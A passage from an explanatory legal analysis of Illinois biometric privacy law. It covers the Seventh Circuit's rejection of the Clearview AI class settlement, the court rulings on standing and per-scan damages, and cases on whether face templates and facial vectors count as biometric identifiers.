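The class's lawyers used confidential financial documents to value Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024, which makes a 23% stake worth $51.75 million. The lawyers would receive 39.1% of any money recovered, which Fortune (2024) estimated at $20 million. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

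Each person with an approved claim would get ten shares of the remaining fund if they had lived in Illinois, five if in California, New York or Virginia, and one if elsewhere in the country. Judge Coleman gave final approval on March 20, 2025.

### What one person would have received

Take the $51.75 million estimate. After the lawyers' 39.1%, about $31.5 million is left. The four representatives would get at most $1,500 each, which is too little to affect the result. The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, so assume 100,000, spread roughly as the population is: 4,000 from Illinois, 20,000 from the other three favored states and 76,000 from everywhere else. The number of shares is then

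(4,000 × 10) + (20,000 × 5) + (76,000 × 1) = 216,000

and each share is worth $31.5 million ÷ 216,000, or about $146.

The second column of figures below keeps the same fund but assumes that people in the favored states claimed at higher rates, with 20,000 claimants from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three and 50,000 from elsewhere. The third returns to the population split but assumes that the settlement master chose the revenue option and that Clearview's revenue over the whole period was $50 million, a figure chosen only for illustration.

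| Claimant lived in | $225 million valuation, claims follow population | $225 million valuation, more claims from favored states | 17% of $50 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $1,460 | $790 | $240 |
| California, New York or Virginia | $730 | $390 | $120 |
| Any other state | $146 | $79 | $24 |

In the first column, Illinois residents would get more than the $1,000 that BIPA sets for a negligent violation, but only because so few people were expected to claim. Divided among half the US population, the net fund would come to less than 20 cents each. Clearview did not know who was in its pictures, so the administrator could not write to them and relied on online advertisements and press releases. Anyone who missed or ignored these would have given up their claims and received nothing.

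For the revenue option to match the $51.75 million estimate, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue between March 2025 and September 2027, or roughly $120 million a year. Judge Coleman approved the deal without examining the company's revenue statements.

### What the objectors said

Sixteen class members objected, and 1,008 people opted out. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, led by Vermont, filed a brief opposing the deal. Two members of the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. They were represented by lawyers from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. According to the group's case page, *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the deal could leave class members with no money and no injunction, and it made them endorse the activity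 they had sued over.

Bott (2026) reported in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal* that the judges had misgivings about the deal at the January 2026 hearing, but also pressed the objectors' lawyer to name a fair alternative given the risk of bankruptcy. In the July 13, 2026, opinion, Judge Hamilton and two colleagues rejected most of the objections.

The Seventh Circuit held that a settlement could be fair without an injunction. Only the Illinois group had BIPA claims, so BIPA could not support a nationwide order, and the ACLU's settlement already kept private customers out of the database. The usual remedy for unjust enrichment is money. Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business, so the class would almost certainly have had to win an injunction at trial, and the trial might have used up whatever money Clearview could pay.

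On appeal, the attorneys general contrasted a possible payment of zero with other privacy settlements that had guaranteed a fixed sum, according to Biometric Update. The judges replied that any stake in a company is uncertain and that this one could also rise in value. They thought the settlement master should probably take the revenue option if nothing else had paid out by the deadline. The value of that option would then matter a great deal, and they criticized the lack of any finding on it. A district judge reviewing another deal like this will have to examine Clearview's finances directly.

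Under the settlement, class members would have received more money the better Clearview did, and Clearview does better by scanning more faces. Weissman and Claypool called this "fundamentally unfair", and Wainer also remarked on it in a law review commentary, *Take It at Face Value*. One objector, who wanted the scanning to stop, told Judge Coleman, "I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt."

The appeals judges called these criticisms thoughtful but gave them little weight, because they depended on untested privacy claims and the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. The judges wrote that legislators should decide whether to allow face search engines. Judge Coleman had reasoned similarly, and had noted that the attorneys general themselves did not want to cut off police access to Clearview. In a footnote, the appeals judges mentioned a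 partial solution from a law review article, which was to let class members sell their shares to one another so that anyone uneasy about owning a stake in Clearview's future could take cash instead.

The settlement would also have released Macy's, which was paying nothing. Judge Coleman accepted this because the evidence showed that Macy's had never held any biometric data itself, and its contract kept Illinois residents out of its searches. The release also covered privacy claims that the plaintiffs had never brought. The appeals court found this normal, since a company that settles expects to end the whole matter. It read the release as excluding claims under laws passed later.

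### Why the court threw the deal out

The only objection that succeeded concerned who had agreed to the split. Once the parties had fixed the size of the stake, every dollar for an Illinois resident came out of someone else's payment. In the first column of the worked example, a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1 would have raised an Ohio claimant's payment from $146 to about $246 and cut an Illinois claimant's from $1,460 to about $740. All four representatives who approved the deal came from the favored states. They also belonged to the nationwide class, so they formally represented Ohio claimants, but they had no reason to argue for a larger Ohio payment.

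Judge Coleman had dismissed this as a general concern without evidence, and said that the ratio reflected the strength of the claims. The appeals court agreed that she might well be right about the order of the groups. But it could not tell whether 10 to 5 to 1 was the right ratio, because no one with only a nationwide claim had bargained over it, and the mediator's statement did not explain how the negotiators had arrived at the numbers. The judges compared the case to an earlier settlement over copyright in electronic databases, in which every representative held several kinds of claim, so none held only the weakest kind. They added that an equal split would have been no better, since it would have given the Illinois group too little.

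The court vacated the approval and sent the case back, requiring that people with only nationwide claims have their own representative and lawyer. It did not find the split unfair. One representative can act for all of them, even though the law differs from state to state, because they all want to negotiate a larger share for their group.

The judges also described the replacement of all eight original representatives as a potential "red flag" and told Judge Coleman to look into the reasons for it if another settlement comes before her. This seems more troubling than the problem with the split, which a new lawyer for the nationwide class can fix. If the people who knew the case best all refused the deal, the lawyers may have been more eager to settle than their clients.

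Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, writing for a law firm's corporate clients in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*, conclude that each group with a conflicting interest needs its own counsel in settlement negotiations. A company sued over scraped photographs of faces that wants a nationwide release will therefore have to negotiate with a lawyer whose job is to get more for people in states without a biometric law.

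### How strong the claims are

To judge whether the settlement was fair, the appeals court had to estimate what the class was giving up. It ranked the BIPA claims first, the other state-specific claims second and unjust enrichment last. It agreed with Judge Coleman that the California, New York and Virginia claims were "novel and untested", because none of those laws specifically targeted biometric data.

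The court called the nationwide unjust enrichment claim speculative, partly because the photographs were already public. The plaintiffs did not allege that Clearview had obtained any of them by hacking or deception. The objectors could not cite a biometric class action in which a court had granted an injunction for unjust enrichment. The claim would also have been very hard to try, because a court generally cannot hold one class trial under dozens of different rules, and Clearview and the class's lawyers counted the separate laws of 46 states and territories.

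This does not contradict the 2022 ruling, in which Judge Coleman wrote that the biometric data in public photographs are not themselves public. BIPA makes it unlawful to scan a face without consent, so an Illinois resident does not have to show that taking the photograph was wrong. Elsewhere, a plaintiff has to persuade a court that it was unjust to use something anyone could see, and it counts against her that the picture was public. An Ohioan whose portrait ends up in the training data of an image model would face the same difficulty.

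The ranking is still an estimate, because the judges were deciding whether Judge Coleman had reasonably approved a compromise, and they had no trial record to work from. Their remark that the objectors had found no statute that Clearview clearly violates does not settle whether Clearview is exempt from BIPA as a government contractor, a question neither court decided.

### Back in the trial court

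The case is again before Judge Coleman. Because the settlement's approval no longer stands, the class members have not released any claims. The parties may negotiate a new deal, which the appeals court said doesn't need to resemble the old one. If they fail, they still have to go through expert evidence, a contested decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action, and motions for judgment without a trial. Each of the eleven cases would then go back to the court where it started. No reports of a new settlement had appeared by early December 2026.

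Clearview's lawyer told the appeals court that the company had been setting aside 17% of its revenue since March 2025. It is unclear what will happen to that money, because the settlement that required Clearview to set it aside no longer has court approval.

A separate California case may reach a jury sooner. In *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, filed in 2021, the plaintiffs claim that the database violates California's constitution, consumer protection laws and privacy laws. Biometric Update reports a trial date of March 1, 2027. In the Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re: Ruling on Submitted Matter*, the judge observed that the federal rulings may influence the court but do not bind it. The jury would hear some of the kinds of claims that the Seventh Circuit considered untested.

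## Private lawsuits and statutory damages

People filed nearly 2,000 lawsuits under BIPA between 2017 and February 2023, according to a Reuters count cited in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023). BIPA lets the people affected sue for fixed damages and lawyers' fees. Texas's biometric privacy law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce, has produced very few cases. A single $1,000 claim is not worth a lawyer's time, but a class action lets one law firm bring ten thousand identical claims against an employer, worth $10 million in total.

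A company's potential liability depends on what a plaintiff has to prove and how many times the same violation counts. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled for plaintiffs on both questions, and in 2024 the legislature partly reversed the second ruling.

### No injury needed beyond the violation

In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach went on a school trip to the Six Flags Great America amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois. His mother had bought him a season pass online, and he had to scan his thumb to collect it. According to the complaint, nobody told either of them in writing what the park would do with the print, and neither signed a release. He never went back, but the park kept the print. An appellate court held that he could not sue over a merely "technical" violation because he was not "aggrieved", the word section 20 uses for people who may sue.

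In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It compared the state's consumer fraud act, which expressly requires actual damage, with the AIDS Confidentiality Act, which lets anyone "aggrieved" sue without proving a loss. The legislature had also used "aggrieved" in BIPA. Illinois courts had held since 1913 that a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal rights, and judges presume that legislators know such precedents.

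The court also reasoned that BIPA's purpose is to give people control over their biometric data, and that they lose this control as soon as a company takes the data without asking. Private suits are the only way to enforce the act, so if people had to wait to sue until a company leaked or misused their data, the law could not prevent the harm it was written to prevent.

The judges added that compliance "should not be difficult" and would probably cost little. That is true of a park with a sign-up desk, but not of a company that scrapes strangers' pictures. The ruling helps those strangers a great deal, because a woman whose photograph ended up in Clearview's database does not have to show that anyone searched for her or mistook her for someone else. She only has to show that the company scanned her face without a release, though she still has to find out that it did.

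### Why some plaintiffs avoid federal court

Federal courts have a stricter rule, called standing. Article III of the US Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to have personally suffered a concrete injury. Illinois courts do not require this, so a BIPA claim that cannot proceed in federal court can still proceed in state court.

In the Seventh Circuit case *Thornley v. Clearview AI, Inc.* (2021), the plaintiffs argued that they had no standing, and Clearview argued that they did. Melissa Thornley had sued Clearview in Cook County in March 2020 for breaking the Act's rules on retention policies, consent and profit. Clearview moved the case to federal court, as defendants may do with large class actions. Thornley dropped it and filed a narrower one in May. The new case included only the claim under section 15(c), which bans profiting from biometric data. Its class was limited to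 people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation itself. Clearview moved that case to federal court too, and Judge Coleman sent it back to state court.

The Seventh Circuit agreed with her. It described section 15(c) as a rule about a market, comparing it to federal regulations that let people own certain birds' feathers but not sell them. A breach of such a rule does not by itself injure anyone in particular. Judge Wood wrote that the result might have been different if Thornley had alleged that Clearview had deprived her of the chance to profit from her own data, or that selling it had spread the invasion of her privacy to more people.

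The court also reviewed its earlier decisions on the other duties, which held that collecting data without notice and consent is a concrete injury, and so is keeping data unlawfully. Failing to publish a retention policy is not, because the company owes that duty to the public generally. A plaintiff who wants to be sure of staying in state court may therefore have to give up the consent claim, as Thornley did, even though it is the clearest claim against a company that scans scraped photographs.

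### A claim for every scan

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant where employees scanned a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use the computers. She alleged that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. White Castle replied that she had sued too late, because her claim arose with her first scan under the act, in 2008. The Illinois Supreme Court had ruled two weeks before deciding her case that the time limit is five years, according to the law firm Tucker Ellis. Cothron argued that each scan gave her a new claim.

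In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court sided with Cothron by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that a company can "collect" or "capture" the same fingerprint more than once, and that White Castle's system had to capture the print at each scan to compare it with the stored copy. It applied the same reasoning to each transmission to the outside firm that checked the prints. It read "unless it first" in section 15(b) as setting when a company must get consent, not as limiting the rule to the first scan.

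Justice Overstreet, writing for the three dissenters, argued that a company can obtain a fingerprint only once, because later scans give it no new information. He pointed out that, under the majority's reading, employees would have a reason to delay suing while their damages grew. A company that sold someone's fingerprint to a stranger would owe at most $5,000, while an employer that used it to unlock a computer could owe hundreds or thousands of times as much.

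White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million each. The majority held that courts must apply clear wording even when the result is harsh. It also noted that under the Act a successful plaintiff "may" recover damages, so a judge can award less, and it found no sign that the legislature wanted to destroy businesses. It asked the legislature to clarify its intent.

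The dissent's argument is weaker for scraped photographs than for time clocks. An employer learns nothing new about an employee's fingerprint from a second scan, but a second photograph of a face gives a search engine another web page to link to, from which its customers may learn more about the person.

### The 2024 amendment and pending cases

The Illinois General Assembly responded by amending the act in August 2024. Under subsection (b) of *740 ILCS 14/20*, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person "using the same method of collection" commits one violation, for which the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". Subsection (c) applies the same rule to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

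Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, lawyers who advise employers, point out in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026) that the amendment capping damages does not expressly limit recovery for breaches of the rules on retention, profit or security. A person may also recover a second award if a company collects their data by a second method or shares it with a second recipient.

The legislature did not say whether the cap applied to lawsuits already under way, and federal trial judges disagreed. The Seventh Circuit settled the question for federal courts on April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, which comes to $7.5 million at $5,000 a scan. At the hearing, one judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according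 to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

In Illinois, when an amendment does not mention pending cases, changes to people's rights and duties apply only to later conduct, while procedural changes apply immediately, including to pending cases. Illinois courts treat changes to remedies as procedural. The Seventh Circuit noted that legislators had amended section 20, which covers damages, but not the duties in section 15. It read *Cothron* as a decision about when a claim arises, not about how much the plaintiff recovers. Damages were probably already discretionary, so the amendment did not take away anything plaintiffs were sure to receive.

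The plaintiffs reasonably answered that the amendment turns thousands of violations into "a single violation". That wording sounds like a change to what counts as a wrong. The judges conceded that *Cothron* sometimes used "claim" and "violation" interchangeably.

The ruling is also only a prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and it does not bind state courts. Several state courts had held that the amendment was not retroactive, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. The state's appellate courts had not yet ruled on the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn published *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

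This gives plaintiffs a second reason to prefer state court if a company scanned them before August 2024, as Clearview did with billions of pictures. The federal ruling may also move some of their cases to state court, because an individual suing under state law in federal court generally needs a claim worth more than $75,000. John Gregg, another plaintiff in the appeal, alleged at least 700 violations by his employer, but limiting him to a single recovery put his claim below that threshold, according to Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*. If a federal judge sends such a case back, the plaintiff can ask the state judge for the per-scan damages that the federal courts have ruled out.

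### What scraped photographs would cost

Suppose a company scrapes 40 photographs of a woman in Peoria and computes a facial vector from each without asking her. Suppose also that an image model's training set includes 40 pictures of each of five million Illinois residents, and that the developer computed vectors for all of them. The table counts only the consent claim under section 15(b).

| Who is claiming | Rule | Negligent, $1,000 | Reckless or intentional, $5,000 |
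|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 40 photographs | One claim per scan | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| One person, 40 photographs | One recovery per person | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Five million people, 40 photographs each | One claim per scan | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Five million people, 40 photographs each | One recovery per person | $5 billion | $25 billion |

These are upper limits, reached only if BIPA applies to what the developer did, a court lets all five million people sue together, and the judge awards the full sum. If the developer collected fewer pictures per person, only the rows calculated per scan would be lower.

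The woman probably cannot avoid the cap by arguing that each photograph produces a different vector, so the company did not collect "the same biometric identifier" 40 times. Two readings of one finger also differ slightly, and the legislature meant the cap to cover repeated readings of one finger. She would have a better argument if the company used two methods, such as scraping some pictures and buying others from a data broker.

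Whether the developer owes $5 billion or $25 billion depends on its state of mind. It could claim it honestly believed the exclusion for photographs covered its work, but that claim became less plausible after judges in two courts rejected the same argument from Clearview.

BIPA cases can still be large despite the cap on recoveries. Young (2026) reported in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* that a claim against Apple over face data in its Photos app was worth up to $32.5 billion. A judge has since decertified one of the three classes, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*.

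Class actions also continue in the cases that the Seventh Circuit decided. Potentially thousands of truck drivers can proceed against Union Pacific, according to Bilyk (2026), *Truck drivers’ class action against Union Pacific proceeds*. A federal judge has certified classes against Universal Intermodal, a defendant in the same appeal, according to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*.

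### What companies have actually paid

Four large technology companies settled BIPA class actions over face data before the *Cothron* ruling. The last two columns show how many people each settlement could have paid in full, ignoring lawyers' fees. The final row shows the estimated value of the stake in Clearview that the class accepted and the appeals court rejected.

| Company | Settlement | People it could pay at $1,000 | People it could pay at $5,000 |
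|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $650 million | 650,000 | 130,000 |
| Google | $100 million | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| TikTok | $92 million | 92,000 | 18,400 |
| Snap | $35 million | 35,000 | 7,000 |
| Clearview (rejected) | $51.75 million | 51,750 | 10,350 |

Illinois has more than 12 million residents, and each of the four technology companies had far more users there than its settlement could have paid the full statutory amount. The statutory sum is therefore a starting point for bargaining. A company that expects to win may still pay a lot to avoid a trial. A one-in-ten chance of losing $5 billion, for example, is an expected loss of $500 million.

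Clearview's case was different because the company did not have enough money to pay. If its database included five million Illinois residents, the lowest statutory award would be about 22 times the $225 million at which the class's lawyers valued the company. Even if those residents took over the whole business, each would own a share worth $45. Judges' discretion under *Cothron* does not solve this problem. A judge who wants to avoid destroying a business will award less against a poor company than a rich one for the same number of scans, even if the poor company built its whole business on them.

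### Are private suits a good way to enforce the law?

The main argument for private suits is that they work without a regulator. According to Cothron, White Castle did not ask for consent for ten years, then did so in 2018, when BIPA suits had become common. Less than four months after the first class action against it, Clearview promised to drop its private and Illinois customers. These examples do not prove that lawsuits caused the changes. Clearview, for instance, also faced bad publicity and a leaked client list. But no Illinois agency was responsible for making either company change.

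In a separate opinion in *Thornley*, Judge Hamilton worried that as courts made private suits under federal statutes harder to bring, Congress would have to rely more on federal agencies, which can bring a case without having been injured.

The main argument against private lawsuits is that lawyers can demand so much money over a missing form that no company will risk fighting in court. *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, says that since *Cothron*, plaintiffs' lawyers have often used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate their settlement demands. The firm defends companies and gives no figures. White Castle's estimate that it could owe $17 billion is better evidence, because it came from the ordinary use of a fingerprint reader. Critics also object to lawyers' fees, such as the 39.1% share in the Clearview class action.

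The amendment has curbed the most extreme potential damages, at least in federal court. Experts expect *Clay* to lower settlement values, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). By White Castle's own figures, quoted in the *Cothron* dissent, the company would owe between $19 million and $95 million for one violation of each rule per worker. Liability of that size still gives employers a good reason to get workers' written consent.

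The complaint about technical breaches is also less convincing for scraped photographs than for time clocks. An employee who presses her finger to a reader at least knows that it exists, but someone whose pictures a company has scraped would probably learn of the scan only from the notice that BIPA requires.

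## When a photograph becomes a biometric identifier

Any BIPA claim over scraped pictures must overcome the act's exclusion of photographs. For more than a decade, companies have argued that the exclusion also covers data computed from a photograph, but judges have consistently disagreed. Judges are more divided on whether that data must be able to identify the person, and on when a company that supplies face-matching software possesses the resulting data and when only its customer does.

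### The argument Google lost

Lindabeth Rivera had no Google Photos account. According to her complaint, a Google Photos user in Illinois took about eleven pictures of her in 2015 and 2016, and the phone uploaded them to Google's servers. Google's software then found her face in each picture, measured its contours and made a template. Google used the templates to group pictures of the same person and to estimate age, gender and race. Joseph Weiss, a Google Photos user, sued over about 21 pictures of himself.

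Judge Edmond Chang refused to dismiss their claims in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (2017). Google's argument went as follows:

1. A photograph is not a biometric identifier.
2. Biometric information does not include information derived from anything on the list of exclusions.
3. Measurements taken from a photograph therefore belong to neither category, and a face scan counts only if the company takes it from the person directly.

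Google argued that the act has a "careful structure", in which identifiers come from people and information comes from identifiers. Chang disagreed, because the rule about derived information appears only in the definition of biometric information. The act lists a scan of face geometry as an identifier and does not say where the scan must come from. A fingerprint counts whether it is in ink or a digital image. Chang thought the category of biometric information was meant to stop companies from escaping the law by converting a scan into a code or an ID number.

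Chang wrote that Google would not have violated the act if it had stored Rivera's photographs without measuring her face, and that a journalist who records a voice without making a voiceprint would not violate it either.

Google had little historical evidence. It cited Ryg's speech about Pay By Touch, which took fingerprints in person, and noted that legislators had dropped the words "facial recognition" from an earlier draft. Chang replied that legislators might have cut the words because they were redundant, or because a "scan of facial recognition" hardly makes grammatical sense. Google also warned that the act would apply to anyone who sorts family pictures on a home computer. Chang thought that courts might find that such a person collects nothing or is not negligent. If such a person would be liable, that could be a reason to amend the act, but not to ignore its wording.

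As a fallback, Google argued that it had done nothing in Illinois. Chang let the claims continue because the plaintiffs lived there, the pictures were taken there, and the phones uploaded them from Illinois internet addresses. He wrote that the location of the scanning would matter but might not be decisive. An Illinois resident whose picture a crawler copies from a website has a weaker case on this point, because she may be able to show only that she lives in the state.

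Chang left open the possibility that the evidence would show that Google's templates were not face scans, but the case ended before anyone had to decide that. *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds*, by Google's lawyers at Perkins Coie, reports that the company won in December 2018 because the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury.

Later judges have read the exclusion as Chang did. In *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022), which concerned software that compares a person's photograph with their identity card, another federal judge in Chicago noted that Illinois courts had "uniformly rejected the argument that BIPA exempts biometric data extracted from photographs". Judges have applied the same reading to Clearview and to the face measurements that IBM took from online pictures.

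### A face that matches nobody

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded pictures of him. He sued over Tag Suggestions, the feature behind Facebook's $650 million settlement, which proposed names for the people in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, describes how the feature worked:

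1. **Detection.** The software looked for faces in the uploaded photograph and cropped out each one.
2. **Alignment.** It centered the face, turned it to the front and scaled it to a standard size.
3. **Representation.** It computed a string of numbers from the face, which Facebook called a face signature.
4. **Classification.** It compared the signature with stored "face templates". Only Facebook users had templates, and the software checked only those of the uploader's connections who had switched on face recognition.

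Facebook then deleted the signature, whether or not it had found a match. The signature existed for a tiny fraction of a second.

The trial judge had ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, because he thought it unreasonable to require consent from total strangers. The appeals judges rejected that reasoning because Section 15(b) protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it must protect people who are not customers. This part of the ruling helps anyone whose face a company has scanned without having any dealings with them.

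Zellmer lost anyway, because the judges concluded that a face signature could not identify him. He had argued that every scan of face geometry should count as an identifier, since the phrase "used to identify" appears only in the definition of biometric information. The judges answered that an identifier, in ordinary English, is something that identifies. They relied on a case in which the US Supreme Court held that a woman who put irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob had not used a chemical weapon, although the statute's definition literally covered her. They also noted that everything on BIPA's list of biometric identifiers is unique to one person.

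For the facts, the judges relied on Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager. He stated that the numbers in a face signature did not correspond to features such as the eyes or nose, that nobody could reconstruct a face from them, and that non-users were anonymous to Facebook. Zellmer replied that the software could predict age and gender from a signature and recorded the coordinates of the face within the picture. This did not persuade the judges, because knowing someone's gender rules out only about half the population. The software had also matched Zellmer to a woman.

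The judges read too much into McCoy's evidence. Nobody can work out a name from a facial vector alone. A vector identifies someone when a computer compares it with another vector that has a name attached, and Facebook used the same kind of vector to identify Zellmer's friends this way. Zellmer's own signature did not identify him because Facebook had no template of him to compare it with and did not keep the signature. The ruling is therefore about how Facebook's system as a whole treated non-users, not about facial vectors in general. In 2019 the same court had described creating a face template from users' pictures as the harm that BIPA targets.

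The judges also contradicted themselves a little. They refused to excuse Meta on the ground that it could not practically get consent from strangers. But one reason they gave for their own reading of "identifier" was that Meta would not have to abandon a popular feature or face perpetual liability.

Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, noted that the Ninth Circuit is not usually the leading authority on an Illinois statute. He expected BIPA litigation to slow down a lot if other courts followed its decision, and thought the Illinois Supreme Court might have to settle the matter if they did not.

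### Hashes, makeup and voices

Four days before *Zellmer*, Judge Sunil Harjani dismissed a case about a different kind of number, the image hash. Mark Martell had uploaded a picture of himself to X, formerly Twitter, which checked it for nudity with Microsoft's PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA computes a hash from an image and compares it with the hashes of other images to find copies. Martell argued that hashing a picture of a face must involve scanning the face.

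In *Martell v. X Corp*, Judge Harjani of the Northern District of Illinois held that Martell had alleged no facts showing that the hash of a photograph contained scans of the faces in it. As far as the complaint showed, the hash recorded the picture as a whole. Harjani wrote that the hash could have been a biometric identifier if the software had scanned the faces and saved the scans in it. This seems right, because a hash of the whole picture can be used to find copies of that picture, while a facial vector can be used to find different pictures of the same person.

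Harjani also held that an identifier must be able to identify someone. He asked how a business could notify, and get consent from, a person it could not identify. That argument is weaker, because a company that cannot find the people in its pictures can still comply with the act by not scanning their faces. The Ninth Circuit had good reason to reject a similar argument from Meta.

Other judges have refused to add the requirement. One, in a case against the security company Brink's, found no support for it in the act's wording. Judge Lindsay Jenkins listed cases on both sides in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (FindLaw), a 2024 ruling on an app that sorts the pictures on Samsung phones. She instead sided with Harjani and the Ninth Circuit, adding that grouping pictures of the same face does not identify anybody, because the phone's owner supplies the name.

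In her view, it matters what else the company knows. CVS, a pharmacy chain, used software to check that customers' passport photographs met the official requirements. A judge dismissed the first complaint because it did not explain how CVS could connect a face scan to a person. The plaintiffs then alleged that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a store terminal before the scan, and the judge let the case continue. Claims over programs that show customers how makeup would look on them have failed for the same reason as the first CVS complaint.

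Under either view, a scan can be a biometric identifier even if the company does not use it to identify anyone. In 2020 a federal court in southern Illinois rejected Apple's argument that its Photos app fell outside the act because Apple did not use the scans to identify people. The court found it enough that the scans could be used that way. The Ninth Circuit adopted the same distinction in *Zellmer*, where Meta won only because it persuaded the judges that identification was impossible.

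Meta has had less success against voiceprint claims than it had against Zellmer. In 2026 a California federal judge refused to throw out an Illinois woman's claims that the company collects voiceprints. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the judge found it still open to dispute whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. Under Chang's reasoning in *Rivera*, a recording, like a photograph, is not a biometric identifier by itself, so the case depends on what Meta did with the recordings and what it could connect them to.

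### Who has the data

The duties in sections 15(a) and 15(b) apply only to a company that possesses or obtains biometric data. Whether a company does so is open to dispute when its software scans faces on a customer's own device.

Samsung's Gallery app scans each saved picture for faces, makes a template of each face and groups pictures with matching templates. The plaintiffs alleged that users could not switch this off, and that Samsung controlled the data because it had designed the app. Judge Jenkins dismissed the case partly because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Samsung could access the templates.

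On August 7, 2026, the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. Judge Lee wrote that "possession", "collect", "capture" and "obtain" all require some control over the data. He drew on dictionaries and on *Cothron*, the White Castle case, in which the Illinois Supreme Court had defined several of the same words. Earlier courts had disagreed about whether control over the software was enough:

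| Case | Product | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021) | Face grouping in Apple's Photos app | Apple could be in possession, because only Apple could reach the data or switch the feature off |
| *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) | Fingerprint and face unlocking on Apple devices | The user captures her own data, with Apple's device as the tool |
| *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024) | Face-scanning software in Windows | Supplying a tool is different from using it |

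Lee preferred the reasoning in *Barnett* and *Bhavilai*. He compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face onto paper. The maker has no control over the portraits, and the artist may choose to draw something other than faces. Lee admitted that the example might stretch the act beyond its limits. It also leaves out the plaintiffs' main complaint, that Samsung's technology scans every face without asking the device's owner.

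The Samsung plaintiffs had no facts showing that the templates ever left their phones. They pointed out that users could back up their pictures to Samsung's servers, but the judges answered that the backup need not include the templates. Samsung stated in its privacy policy that it "may collect" biometrics, which the judges found too general. Lee acknowledged that manufacturers know far more than customers about how their products work, but he expected plaintiffs to look for facts in patents and other public documents before suing.

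The decision may in practice leave other people in the pictures with nobody to sue. Lee described users who voluntarily photograph friends, family and passersby, though a passerby has not volunteered to be photographed. If the phone's owner is the one who captures a passerby's face geometry, the passerby would have to sue the owner, since BIPA's definition of a private entity includes individuals. But Chang had doubted in *Rivera* that courts would hold ordinary users liable.

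Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) advises companies to keep face data on the customer's device, where the company cannot access, modify or use it. The firm notes that the decision binds only federal courts within the Seventh Circuit. But *Barnett* is an Illinois appellate decision, so state courts are likely to reach similar results. The Seventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that the templates were biometric, so Jenkins's view that they were not remains a trial judge's opinion.

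### Apple's encrypted faceprints

Apple's Photos app also groups pictures by face, but some of the results go to Apple's servers. The lawsuit over it began in 2020 as *Hazlitt*. According to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026), Judge Nancy Rosenstengel certified it as a class action on June 5, 2026, for perhaps as many as 6.5 million people. Mealey's' *1 Class, 2 Subclasses Certified In Apple Biometric Data Class Action Case* (2026) reports that she thought one trial could settle for everyone whether Apple had collected or possessed biometric data. Young reported that the Seventh Circuit denied Apple's appeal against certification.

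The two subclasses cover people who stored pictures in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. According to 9to5Mac, both consist of device owners who appear in their own albums, so they exclude the friends and strangers in the owners' pictures.

On September 30, 2026, Rosenstengel ruled on whether the case needed a trial. Apple and the plaintiffs agreed that Apple had no retention policy for the face data and had not asked any Illinois user for written consent. They disputed whether BIPA applied. According to Rijo, a neural network finds the faces in each photograph and draws a box around each one, and the app cuts out a "face crop". The faceprint is a list of 128 numbers, the same length Google's engineers used in *FaceNet*.

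Apple argued that it did not control the faceprints on its servers because end-to-end encryption prevented it from reading them. Judge Rosenstengel disagreed, holding that Apple's ability to lock, move or delete the data was enough for control.

Her standard may be looser than the Seventh Circuit's. Lee had emphasized that the plaintiffs did not allege that Samsung could "access, modify, or use" the data. Deleting a faceprint is arguably modifying it, but Apple cannot use a faceprint it cannot read. If Apple appeals, this is probably its best argument.

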